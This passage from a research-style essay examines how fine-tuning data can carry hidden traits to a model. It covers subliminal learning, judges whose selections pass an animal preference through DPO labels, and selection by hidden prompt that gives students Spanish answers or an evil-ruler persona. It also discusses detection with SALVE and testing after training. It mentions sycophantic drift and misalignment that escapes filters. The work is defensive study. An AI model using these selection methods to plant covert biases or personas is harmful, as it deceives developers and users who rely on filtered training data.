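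GPT-4o and Phi-3-mini don't share a base model, so strong transfer of this kind is unlikely when GPT-4o writes positive examples for Phi-3-mini. Self-generated examples always come from the same base, but a model can't acquire a new trait from its own ordinary answers because it already has any traits they carry.

This changes when the model generating the examples is given an instruction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) points out that the owl experiment is a case of context distillation, in which a model learns to behave without an instruction as it did with one. Duan and colleagues' moral instructions work the same way, except that they wanted the trait. Any side effect of an instruction could transfer too. For example, a model told to answer in the tone of a caring therapist might become more reluctant to disagree with users,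 and a filter for harm would not detect this.

### Traits passed on by selection alone

In the owl experiment, the biased model writes the data. A filter only selects examples, so it seems to have much less scope to influence the model trained on them. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a filter could still pass on a preference in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*.

Their student, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B with no added preference, wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge was another copy of the same model. The researchers measured how much more probable each list became when they told the judge that it loved a particular animal. The list with the biggest increase became the chosen response and the one with the smallest became the rejected response. They then trained the student with DPO and compared it with a control whose judge had no favourite animal.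 These are the shares of test questions on which the trained student gave the target animal a higher probability than the control did:

| Target animal | Normal labels | Chosen and rejected swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | 96% | 4% |
| Cat | 80% | 2% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% |

The preference for lions and cats clearly got through, and swapping the labels reversed it. For pandas, the effect was weak at best.

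This judge was unusual because the researchers read its internal probabilities instead of asking for a verdict. When they asked it to pick the better of two lists by answering with a letter, the preference didn't transfer as expected. For all three animals, students trained on the normal labels liked the target animal *less* on most questions than students trained on the swapped labels. A judge fine-tuned to love the animal transferred the preference better for lions and pandas, but not for cats. GPT-4o's check on Phi-3-mini's answers was probably closer to the letter test, and GPT-4o and Phi-3-mini have different base models. Both differences make this kind of transfer less likely.

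Selection can work across model families, though, when the data is more varied. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started with an ordinary preference dataset and a system prompt for the behaviour they wanted, such as answering in Spanish. They scored each pair by how much the prompt *s* increased a teacher model's preference for the chosen response:

$$w = \log\frac{p(y_w \mid s)}{p(y_l \mid s)} - \log\frac{p(y_w)}{p(y_l)}$$

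A student trained on only the highest-scoring pairs, without the system prompt, answered in Spanish, although the original dataset contained no Spanish. The same method could give a student a favourite animal or the persona of an evil ruler, even when the student and teacher came from different model families.

Their explanation is that almost every example very slightly favours or disfavours a given behaviour. In a random sample these tendencies largely cancel. If someone keeps only the examples that lean one way, the tendencies add up, while the unrelated variation grows more slowly. Suppose each example's tendency is one twentieth the size of its random variation. Over 10,000 examples, the total tendency grows 10,000-fold and the random variation only 100-fold (the square root of 10,000), so the tendency ends up five times as large. For the same reason, averaging can't remove a judge's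 shared preferences.

Self-generated positives are clearly exposed to this problem, since the student wrote every response in Magistrali and colleagues' experiment. But in both studies, the researchers selected examples for how well they fitted a hidden prompt, which a judge looking for safe and useful answers does not do. The judge's own habits might still create a weaker bias, and no experiment here measures how strong that bias would be for an ordinary safety filter.

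A developer can look for such a lean by examining the dataset as a whole. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt that best explains the training data. It first learns a prompt made of numbers instead of words. The model then puts that prompt into words, and SALVE keeps the sentences that make the data most probable. On number lists, it identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while most of the other methods tested never did. It also reliably detected the prompts behind datasets selected with Aden-Ali and colleagues' method. Running SALVE on the responses that GPT-4o accepted might show whether they had anything in common besides being safe and useful.

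### The case for filtering anyway

These findings don't justify leaving visibly harmful responses in the data. Even the hypothetical judge, which accepted a fifth of flawed responses, cut the flawed share from 60% to 25% in the harder case. Overt flaws in positive examples can also do more damage than most of the hidden effects, as they did when Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-mini on human-labelled positives.

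Many of the hidden effects also appeared because researchers designed their experiments to look for them. Li and colleagues trained on the 1,000 worst examples they could find in Alpaca, and Bakman and colleagues wrote test questions to match their training data. A developer who filters ordinary self-generated answers would usually see weaker effects.

But a filter that judges each response separately can't detect a slight preference that recurs across thousands of them, or predict where the model will apply what it learns. Bakman and colleagues conclude that developers can't reliably predict a model's alignment from its training data and need to test the model after training. General benchmarks would have missed most of the misalignment they found, so the tests should include questions that resemble the training prompts but call for a different answer. For a model trained on filtered responses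 to dangerous requests, these would be harmless questions that sound dangerous and harmful ones phrased like the ordinary requests it has learned to help with.
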